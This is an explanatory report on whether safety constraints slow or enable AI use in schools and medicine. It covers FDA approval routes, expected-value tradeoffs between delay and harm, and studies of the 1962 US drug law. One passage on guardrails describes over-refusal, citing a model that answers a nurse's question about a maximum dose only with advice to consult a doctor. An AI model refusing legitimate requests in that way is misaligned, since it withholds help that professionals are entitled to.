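# Do AI safety constraints slow or enable beneficial use in education, health and medicine?

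## What counts as an AI safety constraint, and how could it slow or enable use?

Schools and clinics now use artificial intelligence (AI) every day. Pupils ask chatbots for help with homework, teachers use them to draft lesson plans, and doctors run software that flags findings on scans or writes up consultations. Developers, regulators and institutions limit these systems to prevent harm, but people disagree about how the limits affect the benefits. Some expect AI to do much good in education, health and medicine only if it is made trustworthy first. Others think safety requirements delay its use, and that the delays lead to avoidable deaths and lost learning.

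A safety constraint is any requirement meant to prevent harm by limiting what an AI system may do, who may use it or when its maker may release it. The term covers laws, but also instructions inside a tutoring program or a hospital's rule that a doctor must read every AI-written note before signing it.

AI use has often grown faster than the rules for it. Mote (2026), who leads the EDSAFE AI Alliance, an initiative for safe AI in schools, told a US Senate subcommittee that about 85% of teachers and 86% of students use generative AI (systems that produce text or images). In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none that runs on generative AI, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. The agency asked for advice in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*,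 a non-binding discussion paper. It received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, describes the advice as widely divergent.

### Four kinds of constraint

Some constraints, called guardrails, are built into the model or product. In *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026, England's Department for Education asks that tutoring products withhold full solutions by default. They should start with hints and show a worked answer only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. In a clinic, a developer might let a patient-facing assistant gather symptoms before an appointment but block it from recommending a change of dose.

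Premarket review is a regulator's check of a product before anyone may sell it. In the United States, software that looks for disease on X-rays goes through this review. The closest equivalent in education is the European Union's AI Act, which treats exam-scoring systems as high-risk. According to the European Commission, from 2 December 2027 providers must meet obligations on risk assessment, data quality, documentation and accuracy before putting these systems on the market. Legislators delayed the obligations until then so that companies would have standards and other support in place.

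Conditions of use apply to the people who supply or use an AI product. They include age limits, privacy rules and human oversight, which requires a qualified person to check or approve what the AI does. A clinic may have to tell patients when AI directly affects their care. A US school district's contract with a supplier can include duties under two federal privacy laws, FERPA for student records and COPPA for young children's online data.

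The last kind of constraint, monitoring and liability, applies after release. Manufacturers of medical devices must report adverse events, and the FDA can order a recall under powers listed in its *Regulatory Controls*. Under the English school standards, products should log prompts and responses, and alert the school's safeguarding lead, the person responsible for child protection, when a pupil discloses something worrying. Liability works through the courts, where a doctor who relied on a faulty tool may have to show reasonable care.

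A regulator can trade one kind of constraint for another. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards, so a rule that speeds up release may come with heavier duties later. Any claim about whether "more safety" slows AI down should therefore specify which constraint has changed.

### How the United States sorts medical devices

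Much of the argument about medical AI concerns premarket review, which many products never undergo. AI counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes that the FDA does not typically regulate AI for scheduling, billing or general wellness.

The law sorts products that do count as devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, pose little risk of harm and face only the general controls of registration, good manufacturing practice and proper labelling. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and the FDA can add special controls such as performance standards or patient registries. Class III devices sustain life, are implanted, or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The law also automatically places any device of a type not marketed before 1976 in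 class III. A low-risk product can therefore be in the strictest class just because it is new, until the FDA decides otherwise.

FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes the routes by which a medical device can reach the market. Many class I devices and some class II devices need no submission. Most class II devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Class III devices require premarket approval (PMA), with scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The De Novo route is for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate.

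| Route | What the maker must show | Median review time for AI devices | Standard fee from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Equivalence to a device already on the market | 134 days | $28,653 |
| De Novo | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, with no predicate | 264 days | $191,020 |
| PMA | Valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness for a class III device | 349 days | $636,732 |

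The review times come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which covers 952 AI devices up to June 2024. The fees come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. Of the 952 devices, 925 went through 510(k), 23 through De Novo and 4 through PMA, the strictest form of review.

### How a constraint could slow use

Safety constraints most obviously slow use by adding cost. Makers must pay for testing and hospitals for their own checks, which together usually cost more than the FDA fees. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who studies medical ethics, said in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* that people at major hospital systems put the price of vetting one complex algorithm at $300,000 to $500,000. Small community hospitals cannot pay that, and they may be where the tool would help most.

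Waiting is a separate burden on patients, who go without the tool in the meantime. The median times in the table understate the wait because they exclude the testing done before the maker submits an application.

Both burdens could leave fewer firms in the market, but the evidence is mixed. Small businesses pay a quarter of the standard fee, and they made up 51% of 510(k) submitters and 81% of De Novo submitters in fiscal 2025, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. Fees therefore don't shut small firms out altogether, but these figures leave out firms that considered applying and never did. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, described companies keeping to administrative tools until the FDA makes its demands clear: "No one really wants to be the guinea pig." Companies also have a reason to wait because a device that wins De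 Novo authorisation can serve as the predicate for later ones. The first firm may therefore bear the longer review and the higher fee, while its competitors follow by 510(k).

Guardrails also slow use through over-refusal, when a model refuses or evades a request that is legitimate and safe to answer. For example, a nurse might ask about a maximum dose and be told only to consult a doctor. Safety training may also make a model less useful overall, a loss known as the alignment tax.

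A constraint can also lead people to use less safe alternatives. Will Falk, a fellow at the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, cites the UK Royal College of Physicians as observing that British clinicians without approved decision-support tools turned to ChatGPT and similar systems. If this is common, a strict rule on medical products may make the AI that doctors actually use less safe.

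### How a constraint could enable use

Reducing harm is a benefit in itself and may also protect the market. Sharif Vakili, who runs a company that makes AI for patient follow-up, told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, firms face either a patchwork of rules or bad actors and a reactionary response to them.

Buyers, too, need a way to tell good products from bad. US school districts used an average of 2,982 digital tools each over a school year, according to figures cited by Mote, who says districts routinely buy based on marketing promises or general popularity. Requiring products to be tested and the results published would let better products win on their merits, but only if the tests are informative. The FDA's 510(k) clearance for medical devices often falls short of this. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* notes that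 510(k) does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device, and that the predicate, the existing device to which a new one is compared, may itself have reached the market without rigorous testing.

Governments most readily cite trust as the way safety constraints could enable use. The European Commission presents the AI Act as a way to increase uptake as well as safety, reasoning that people will accept a system more willingly if they know someone has checked it and someone will answer for its failures.

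Clear rules can also help firms and professionals know what is expected of them. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, notes that courts hold doctors to a standard of reasonable care and that guidance from reputable bodies helps to define it. A doctor who followed the guidance could cite it in court. In Britain, Digital Health's *Commission launched to help accelerate NHS use of AI* reported that "regulatory uncertainty" had held back AI note-taking in the health service despite good early tests. Both camps can cite such cases. When a firm waits for the FDA, one camp can blame regulation and the other the lack of it. One way to test these explanations is to see whether firms enter the market once the rules are clear, even if the rules are demanding.

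Finally, insurers can make payment conditional on meeting a safety standard. Cohen says that in almost every US state a hospital needs accreditation from the Joint Commission, a private body, to bill Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes. The Joint Commission has issued AI guidelines with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, but has not yet made them part of accreditation. If it did, hospitals would have a strong reason to follow them. It is less certain that hospitals would then use more AI, since they could also comply by using none.

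### Three meanings of "precondition"

People who call safety a precondition of benefit may be making any of three claims, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to the others.

They may be predicting that people will not use an unsafe tool. The figures for students and teachers show that this is false as a claim about all use, but it could still be true of a hospital board deciding on a purchase, or of a patient deciding whether to let software listen in.

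People who say a safety constraint enables use may also mean that without it nobody can tell whether the tool works. Widespread chatbot use in a school, for example, does not prove that students are learning. Mote similarly warns against mistaking rapid adoption for progress. But existing constraints do not always show whether a tool works. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined summary documents for 717 authorised devices and found prospective testing, which follows new cases as they arise, in 33 of them, or 5%.

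The remaining claim is that an unsafe tool has no benefit. Olivia Bailey, a British education minister, told Parliament in a written answer that "technology is not effective unless it is safe" (Bailey, 2026, *Schools*). Worded this way, the claim is close to a definition, and no study could refute it. It also treats safety as all or nothing. If a note-taking system makes occasional errors but saves a doctor an hour a day, somebody has to weigh the harm against the benefit.

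### Who holds which position

In ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), Neil Lawrence's group at the University of Cambridge rejects the choice between regulating and innovating as a "false dichotomy" and argues that without trustworthy bodies to regulate, evaluate and deploy AI, "much of the innovation we hope for cannot happen." The group was welcoming a report by a UK commission whose members include Lawrence, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. The group also warns that one safeguard, human oversight, can become superficial, with a person nominally responsible for a decision that the system has already settled.

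Falk (2026), in *Governing Generative AI*, takes nearly the opposite view: "the greater risk is over-regulation that stops much needed system innovation." He is giving his own view, as the Institute takes no position. His main example is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. By August 2025, 28% of Canadian physicians used one, under procurement rules that left responsibility with the clinician. Falk would exempt tools that support clinical judgement from device approval, but not tools that replace it. He therefore argues against one kind of constraint, pre-sale review to fixed specifications, but supports another, in which regulators measure error rates, test for bias, and set requirements according to how much autonomy a system has.

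The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, told the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" risks delaying patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber asks for requirements that rise smoothly with risk, arguing that sharp category lines would tempt manufacturers to design products around the category boundaries instead of the actual risks.

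Cohen wants regulation wherever medical AI carries medium or high risk, and he counts a hospital's internal review as regulation. He thinks putting everything through the FDA would often be too slow and expensive. He also objects to making each hospital repeat the same checks, and would prefer more centralised evaluation with shared results.

The arguments in education are similar. Mote calls safety "a necessary condition for the use of AI in education." An official English study of early-adopter schools and colleges is titled *‘The biggest risk is doing nothing’* (2025). The OECD's *Designing safe AI systems for education* (2026) recommends starting with strong guardrails and increasing autonomy over time.

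The medical positions differ less than their slogans suggest. Falk, Cohen and the Chamber all want the burden to increase with the risk, and Lawrence's group wants institutions that can judge that risk. They disagree about what should happen while a tool's risk is still unknown. Falk would allow supervised tools into use and measure them there, whereas the Cambridge group holds that innovation depends on the capacity to evaluate and monitor.

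### What would settle it

Testing whether a constraint causes a change in outcomes requires comparing the same tool with and without it, among similar users, and measuring health or learning. Comparing regulated tools with unregulated ones can't isolate the constraint's effect, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. For example, purpose-built school software differs from a consumer chatbot in design, price and the pupils who use it, and Canada differs from Britain in more than its rules on AI scribes.

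Researchers can test a guardrail by randomly giving half of a group of pupils a tutor that offers only hints and the other half the same model with full answers allowed, then testing everyone without it. They can't randomly assign a national approval law, so they have to look for past differences in timing or rules, such as a product that reached two countries at different dates or a type of device that a regulator moved from one class to another. They then need to count both false approvals, which let harmful or useless products through, and false rejections, which keep out or delay good ones. False approvals show up in adverse-event reports. False rejections are harder to see because patients who would have done better with an unavailable tool rarely know it.

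Comparing the same tool with and without a constraint shows which harms the constraint prevents and which legitimate requests it blocks. Even a perfect comparison misses tools that nobody built because of the constraint, and tools that found buyers only because it existed. To measure these effects, researchers have to follow a whole market before and after the constraint changes.

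## How can the cost of delay be weighed against the cost of harm?

Wrongly approving a medical tool and wrongly rejecting one can both lead to deaths. To compare these errors, a regulator has to measure both losses in the same unit, such as deaths or years of healthy life lost, and multiply each by its probability.

### Why false approvals draw more blame

The economist Alex Tabarrok (2015) argued on the blog Marginal Revolution that the FDA has an incentive to delay new drugs. If it approves a bad drug, newspapers can find some of the victims and blame the agency for their deaths, but if it keeps out a good one, "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard." A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, similarly argues that fear of blame has led the FDA to demand certainty that products will do no harm.

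These arguments concern motives and don't measure how much delay the fear of blame causes. Delay can also bring criticism. In a statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), a member of Congress faulted the FDA for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, even though advocates and scientists thought the trial unethical. But those patients knew which treatment they were waiting for, unlike most people harmed by a false rejection.

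### A worked example

Suppose a developer has built an AI tool that guides the treatment of severe infections. If the tool is good, it will prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and if it is bad, it will cause 2,000 a year. Experts think there is an 80% chance that it is good, and the regulator is planning for the next five years.

The regulator could allow the tool into hospitals now and never check it again. It could require a one-year trial and release the tool only if the trial shows it is good. Or it could allow the tool in now, monitor the results and withdraw it after a year if it proves bad. The table assumes that the trial and the monitoring are always accurate, and leaves out the few patients in the trial.

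| Option | Lives saved if the tool is good | Lives saved if it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, no monitoring | 5,000 | −10,000 | 2,000 |
| One-year trial, then launch | 4,000 | 0 | 3,200 |
| Launch now, withdraw a bad tool after a year | 5,000 | −2,000 | 3,600 |

Each average weights the good outcome by 0.8 and the bad one by 0.2. For the monitored launch, the average is 0.8 × 5,000 − 0.2 × 2,000 = 3,600 lives saved. On average, the trial saves 1,200 more lives than an unmonitored launch but 400 fewer than a monitored one.

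The ranking depends on the probability *p* that the tool is good. An unmonitored launch matches the trial when 5,000*p* − 10,000(1 − *p*) = 4,000*p*, which gives *p* = 10/11, or about 0.91. A monitored launch matches it when 5,000*p* − 2,000(1 − *p*) = 4,000*p*, which gives *p* = 2/3. The monitored launch and the trial lead to the same outcome from the second year on, so the monitored launch is worthwhile if its expected benefit in the first year exceeds its expected harm.

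For a tool with a chance between two thirds and 0.91, the right choice depends on how well monitoring works. Each year that a bad tool stays in use leads to 400 deaths on average, so the trial is better if monitoring takes more than two years to detect the problem. The trial is also better if monitoring works within a year but catches fewer than three in four bad tools. A regulator that relaxes premarket review in exchange for monitoring, as the FDA is considering for generative AI, therefore needs to know how quickly and reliably hospitals would notice a failure.

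Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, analyse this choice in general terms. In their model, costly testing comes before launch, and learning can continue afterwards until bad news leads to withdrawal. They conclude that when a regulator requires authorisation, it should be lenient in granting it. Liability can discourage a developer from launching at all, so they recommend shielding a product from liability if it would greatly benefit people other than its developer. If those wider benefits are small, liability is useful because it discourages too much experimentation.

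### What trust does to the result

The table assumes that the same number of doctors and patients use the tool whichever option the regulator chooses, but some might refuse an untested tool. If the untested tool reaches only a fraction *u* of the users that a tested one would, its benefits and harms both shrink in proportion, and the monitored launch saves 3,600*u* lives. This is fewer than the trial's 3,200 when *u* is below 0.89, so losing slightly more than a tenth of users would rank the monitored launch below the trial.

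That calculation assumes that the lost users stay away for all five years. If a year of good monitoring results persuades them to return, the launch saves 3,200 + 400*u* lives, which is more than the trial saves at any level of use. The argument that the trust gained from testing makes up for the delay therefore depends on early distrust lasting.

### How strict should the test be?

Real trials can give wrong results. An ineffective drug usually has a 2.5% chance of passing a drug trial, and in many trials a drug that works has an 80% chance. If the one-year trial in the example had the same chances of passing bad and good tools, it would save 2,520 lives instead of 3,200. Of the 680 lives lost, 640 would be lost by rejecting a good tool and 40 by approving a bad one. A looser threshold might therefore save more lives.

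Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the best threshold for 25 leading causes of premature death in the United States. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Here the cost is harm to patients, and money doesn't enter into it. The drug either works, with an effect of one eighth of a standard deviation, or does nothing except cause side effects. Half the patients in the trial receive it, and the rest receive a placebo or the existing treatment. The expected harm is:

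(1 − *p*) × *c*₁ × (α*N* + *n*) + *p* × *c*₂ × *N* × (β + γ*n*)

In this formula, *p* is the chance that the drug works, *N* is the number of people with the disease, and *n* is the number of patients in each half of the trial. An ineffective drug passes with probability α and does harm *c*₁ to each person who takes it. An effective drug fails with probability β, and each patient who goes without it suffers harm *c*₂. The term γ*n* accounts for delay, since a larger trial takes longer and everyone with the disease waits. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004 and *p* at 0.5, then searched for the trial size and threshold that minimized the total.

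They estimated the harms from the US Burden of Disease Study 2010. A disease's severity, *c*₂, is its deaths plus the years people lived with disability because of it, divided by its deaths plus the number of people living with it. Deaths count in full, and years with disability are weighted by how bad the disability is. They applied the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment and used the result, 0.07, as *c*₁ for every drug.

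| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best threshold for α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

For pancreatic cancer, missing a drug that works does about ten times as much harm per patient as taking one that doesn't. Patients have little to lose, so the best trial is small and has a lenient threshold for approval. Prostate cancer has a low severity score, partly because existing treatments work fairly well, so side effects outweigh the harm of missing a new drug. The customary 2.5% false-positive threshold is therefore too loose for prostate cancer.

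The published version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), also titled *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The 2015 figure of 27.9% is slightly above the pancreatic cancer range, but the conclusion is the same.

In the 2015 results, the best threshold is looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases, which supports Tabarrok's complaint about caution. However, the list covers only major killers, so it offers little evidence about drugs for milder conditions. The results are sensitive to *p*. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works rises from 50% to 60%, the best threshold rises to 51.2%, at which more than half of the ineffective drugs would pass. The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, although firms might submit weaker drugs if they knew the test was easier.

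The FDA has begun to allow this kind of reasoning. It issued guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices in 2010 but did not do the same for drugs, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). In January 2026 the agency published a draft for drugs, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The draft describes 2.5% as the usual limit, but says that a trial's criteria for success could instead minimise the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one. The criteria could also reflect how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. The same reasoning would let an AI tool for a clinic with no specialist pass an easier test than one meant to replace a specialist.

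### How approval could create confidence

Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that patients take whatever the regulator approves. With a threshold of 27.9% and even odds that each drug works, about 22% of approved drugs would be useless, compared with about 3% under the usual rules. Doctors might then reasonably become more reluctant to prescribe new drugs.

*Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) offers a theory of how approval affects demand. A 2009 working version, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, sets out the mathematics. In the model, a firm has a better estimate of its product's quality than the regulator does, but neither knows the quality exactly. The firm can run up to two experiments, each of which publicly succeeds or fails, before it submits the product or gives up. The regulator requires higher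 quality than the firm would accept for itself.

Without a regulator, a firm would sell its product immediately, because experiments cost money. The regulator's power to refuse approval forces the firm to produce evidence, so buyers of approved products are less uncertain about what they are getting.

Consumers in the model use one product at a time, learn from experience and switch when another looks better. Because they lose something by abandoning a product, they hesitate to leave a mediocre one for something they know little about. Evidence from the approval process reduces this hesitation, so they move to better products sooner. They may even choose an approved product before an equally good unapproved one that looks slightly better at first. These results hold even if consumers don't dislike risk and approval doesn't raise the average quality of products.

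The cost of switching matters here because someone who could try a product and drop it for free would have a reason to prefer an uncertain one, which might turn out to be excellent. The assumption that switching is costly seems reasonable in a hospital, where new software means retraining staff and changing routines.

Carpenter and colleagues predict more use of superior products, and say that restrictions on entry may coincide with more use overall. In the working version, they support this with Law's 2003 finding that US state food regulation was associated with higher consumption of the regulated foods, although those laws did not require approval in the model's sense. They also argue there that cost-benefit studies that count only safety, such as Sam Peltzman's work on US drug regulation, are biased because they omit the effect on confidence.

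The theory has limits that matter for AI. Confidence comes from the experiments that approval forces firms to run, so a route such as 510(k), which doesn't always require new clinical evidence, may create little confidence. Consumers must also be able to see the results easily and believe them. If they think the firm has fooled the regulator or is colluding with it, the effect disappears. The model also leaves out sudden safety disasters. Surveys and experiments are needed to test whether approval raises trust in AI in practice.

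### When the assumptions fail

The worked example assumes the regulator knows the probability is 0.8. In practice someone has to estimate it, often from data supplied by the developer, who wants to launch. Even a modest error can matter. At 0.6 the trial beats the monitored launch by 200 lives, and at 0.9 it loses by 700. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to justify their starting probabilities and to check how a trial would perform under pessimistic ones. A regulator without a good estimate might prefer the trial simply because its worst outcome is zero lives saved, while the monitored launch could lose 2,000.

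Some harms continue after the regulator withdraws the tool, although the example assumes they stop. A missed cancer can kill years later, and a pupil who relied on a faulty tutor may struggle with everything that builds on what the tutor taught. If a year's use of a bad tool caused more than 2,000 further deaths after withdrawal, the monitored launch would lose its advantage. Withdrawal can also be expensive once hospitals have reorganised around a product. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies cases where important information appears only after launch but undoing the decision is costly. It finds that a regulator should sometimes commit in advance not to reopen its decision. In such cases regulators can't rely on later correction to make up for a weak check at the start.

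Finally, the calculation treats each tool as separate from the others. A scandal over one AI tool could turn patients and hospitals against good ones, and a false approval would then do more harm than the deaths it caused directly. In the example, running the trial would be the better choice if the failure of a bad tool led to more than 2,000 deaths because patients and hospitals avoided other tools. One false approval can also lead to others if a faulty device becomes the predicate for later ones. A false rejection can likewise lead investors to abandon similar tools before anyone has tested them.

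## Did stricter drug approval cost more lives than it saved?

In 1962 the United States began to require proof that a new drug works before its maker could sell it. Economists have argued ever since about whether patients benefited, and their studies quantify the tradeoff between false approvals and false rejections. The law probably led to fewer new drugs. The number of lives lost as a result is much less certain, partly because the best-known study measured benefits in dollars.

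### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, judged that its maker had not tested it adequately. But American doctors were already giving it to patients as an experimental drug. According to *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977), 1,200 of them received more than 2.5 million tablets. About 20,000 patients got the drug, and ten babies were born with deformities as a result. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that it was experimental.

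The 1938 law in force at the time required evidence of safety before sale but left testing on patients almost unsupervised. The 1962 amendments made firms submit a plan for human tests and obtain the patients' consent.

Congress also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, although this had little to do with thalidomide, and removed the time limit on the FDA's decisions. Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* traces the effectiveness rule to Senate hearings that began in 1959, where critics complained that firms charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. He thinks Congress would probably not have acted on that complaint without the thalidomide scandal.

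Drug applications became far longer. Seidman cites the drug company Parke-Davis, which submitted 73 pages for an expectorant in 1948, 430 pages for another drug in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### Peltzman's estimate

Peltzman, an economist, published his study in 1973. He first estimated how many new drugs firms would have introduced without the amendments, counting only drugs made of a single compound that nobody had sold before. His model assumes that firms want more drugs on the market when they expect demand to grow, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number that already exist:

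new drugs = *a* + *b* × prescriptions sold + *c* × spending on doctors − *k* × drugs already developed

The prescription and spending figures are logarithms of three-year averages from about two years earlier, because a drug then took about two years to develop. Peltzman fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962, where it explained 80% of the variation. The value of *k* was 0.67, so firms closed about two thirds of the gap each year. For the years after 1962, the equation predicts an average of 41 new drugs a year, but firms introduced about 16.

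A fall of that size would do no harm if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman estimated their value using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they did pay. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the surplus is half the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the actual price, multiplied by the quantity sold. He measured prices relative to older drugs for the same conditions.

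| | Drugs introduced 1960–62 | Drugs introduced 1964–69 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price any buyer would pay (older drugs = 1) | 1.872 | 1.390 |
| Actual price (older drugs = 1) | 1.199 | 1.094 |
| Typical share of prescriptions in their categories | 12.6% | 5.5% |
| Size of those categories, valued at older drugs' prices | $1.22 billion | $1.20 billion |
| Consumer surplus per year | $51.9 million | $9.9 million |

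For the earlier drugs, the calculation is ½ × (1.872 − 1.199) × 0.126 × $1.22 billion, or about $52 million. Each year's new drugs were therefore worth $42 million a year less to buyers after the law than before it. Drugs stay useful for a long time, so Peltzman treated the loss as permanent and discounted it at 10% a year, which gives a total loss of $420 million for each year's new drugs.

Before 1962, buyers might have overvalued new drugs because salesmen had misled their doctors. Peltzman reasoned that, if so, demand would have dropped as doctors gained experience with the drugs, but he found hardly any drop. Drugs from 1960–62 held 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories both one year and four years after launch, with slightly lower prices at four years. By this measure, buyers wasted only $0.4 million on ineffective new drugs in the first year.

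As a check, he took a deliberately harsh reading of the American Medical Association's drug evaluations, which implied that the law saved buyers $100 million to $150 million a year. He would cut that figure by more than half because doctors gradually abandon poor drugs. He set these savings against losses of $300 million to $400 million from the missing drugs and $50 million from weaker price competition. He concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all their drug spending.

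### Did the law cause the fall?

The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, adds that other countries saw a similar decline, and that drug firms may have voluntarily become more careful after thalidomide. Peltzman replied that market conditions alone explained the early fall in his model, and that the same conditions should have brought a recovery by the mid-1960s. This is a fair answer, but the model uses 15 years of data and cannot detect a change in public mood that coincided with the law.

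Comparing the United States with Britain helps separate the effect of American regulation from a worldwide decline, which would have affected both countries. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a 54% fall relative to Britain. Peltzman's model puts the fall at 66% for 1966–71. He thought the British comparison understated the effect, because many firms that launched drugs in Britain also sold in the United States and might abandon a drug entirely if American testing made it unprofitable. Gieringer also cites a study by Steven Wiggins that used only data from the 1970s and found that regulation had cut new drug introductions by 60%. Regulation probably caused most of the decline, though Peltzman's claim that it caused all of it is harder to support.

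FDA officials raised a different objection at Senate hearings in 1973. They said that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years, so only the number of minor ones had fallen. Peltzman answered that the agency's list of important drugs was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of it showed a significant decline.

### Could doctors tell which drugs worked?

Peltzman inferred a drug's value from whether doctors kept prescribing it. Gieringer doubts that sales are a good measure of a drug's health benefits, since worthless patent medicines once sold very well. Seidman explains why doctors might not notice that a drug is worthless. They neither pay for it nor take it, and because many people recover anyway, doctors learn little from their own patients without large controlled experiments. Steady demand over four years could mean that the drugs worked, or that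 nobody could tell whether they did. If nobody could tell, the law gave doctors knowledge that they had no other way to get, and pre-1962 sales figures don't measure the value of that knowledge.

Peltzman did have evidence that doctors learned. Sixteen drugs from 1960–62 that he classed as doubtful, based on the medical association's evaluations, lost an average of 13% of their market share each year. In hospitals, where committees of specialists often chose the drugs, new drugs at first made up 5.6% of spending in the relevant categories, compared with 14.0% elsewhere. Four years after launch, the figures were 11.8% and 13.6%, as the specialists had come to share the ordinary doctors' view.

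The same evaluations also provide the best evidence for the law. Peltzman classed 20% of drugs from 1960–62 as doubtful (16 of 80), but only 10% of those from 1964–70 (9 of 94). A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and he gave it little weight, but a rule that screened out some useless drugs would produce this pattern.

His sales figures also count against the theory that approval makes buyers more confident. If proof of effectiveness had reassured doctors, each new drug should have sold better than before, but each took about 0.1% of all prescriptions in both periods. The comparison is imperfect because drugs already needed FDA clearance for safety before 1962, so doctors already had some official assurance.

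### From dollars to lives

Peltzman's article doesn't cover drug safety, which he addressed in a longer study. Seidman reports that in that study Peltzman thought it safest to conclude that the amendments had so far neither significantly improved safety nor delayed any extraordinary advance. He still believed the country would do better to accept a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major new treatments. That is a judgement about future risks, and it doesn't show that the law had already caused more deaths than it prevented.

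Gieringer tried to count deaths directly by looking at the diseases where new drugs had made the most difference, such as high blood pressure and stroke. He estimated that drug advances between 1960 and 1977 had lowered the annual US death rate by 33 to 68 per 100,000 people. He assumed that a one-year delay in a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year causes 1,000 deaths. On that assumption, delaying all of those advances by a year would have caused roughly 73,000 to 150,000 deaths in a population of about 220 million.

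Known drug disasters are much smaller than this. Oraflex, an arthritis drug that the FDA approved in 1982 through a fast-track procedure, poisoned 61 people in Britain and 11 in the United States before it left the market. But the figures for lives saved are Gieringer's best guesses, based on mortality statistics and talks with medical experts. They show how many lives a year's delay would lose, but not that the FDA caused such a delay. The comparison also leaves out the disasters that stricter testing prevented, which nobody can count.

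William Wardell, a pharmacologist whose work Seidman describes, studied particular drugs sold in Britain but not in the United States. He concluded that caution had done Americans more harm than good. His examples included practolol and oxprenolol, heart drugs that suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not take the only American alternative. Other side effects of these drugs emerged after they went on sale in Britain, so the delay also gave Americans some protection.

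The FDA told the Senate in 1973 that Americans were missing no valuable drugs, but the head of its drugs bureau withdrew the statement the next year. The agency had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. FDA staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs, had blocked them. After managers reorganised the department, approvals resumed under the same law. Some of the lag therefore came from how the FDA ran its reviews, which it could change without lowering the standard of proof.

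### What happened when review became faster

In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees and the FDA has to review their applications faster. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) observes that the agency demands strict evidence from drug makers, yet no accepted method existed for judging the agency's own record. The paper proposes a method and applies it to the fee law.

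An earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), estimates that faster review caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. A life-year is one additional year of life for one person. The paper calls the figure an extreme upper bound because it assumes that the fee law was responsible for every drug withdrawn since the law began and that those drugs helped nobody.

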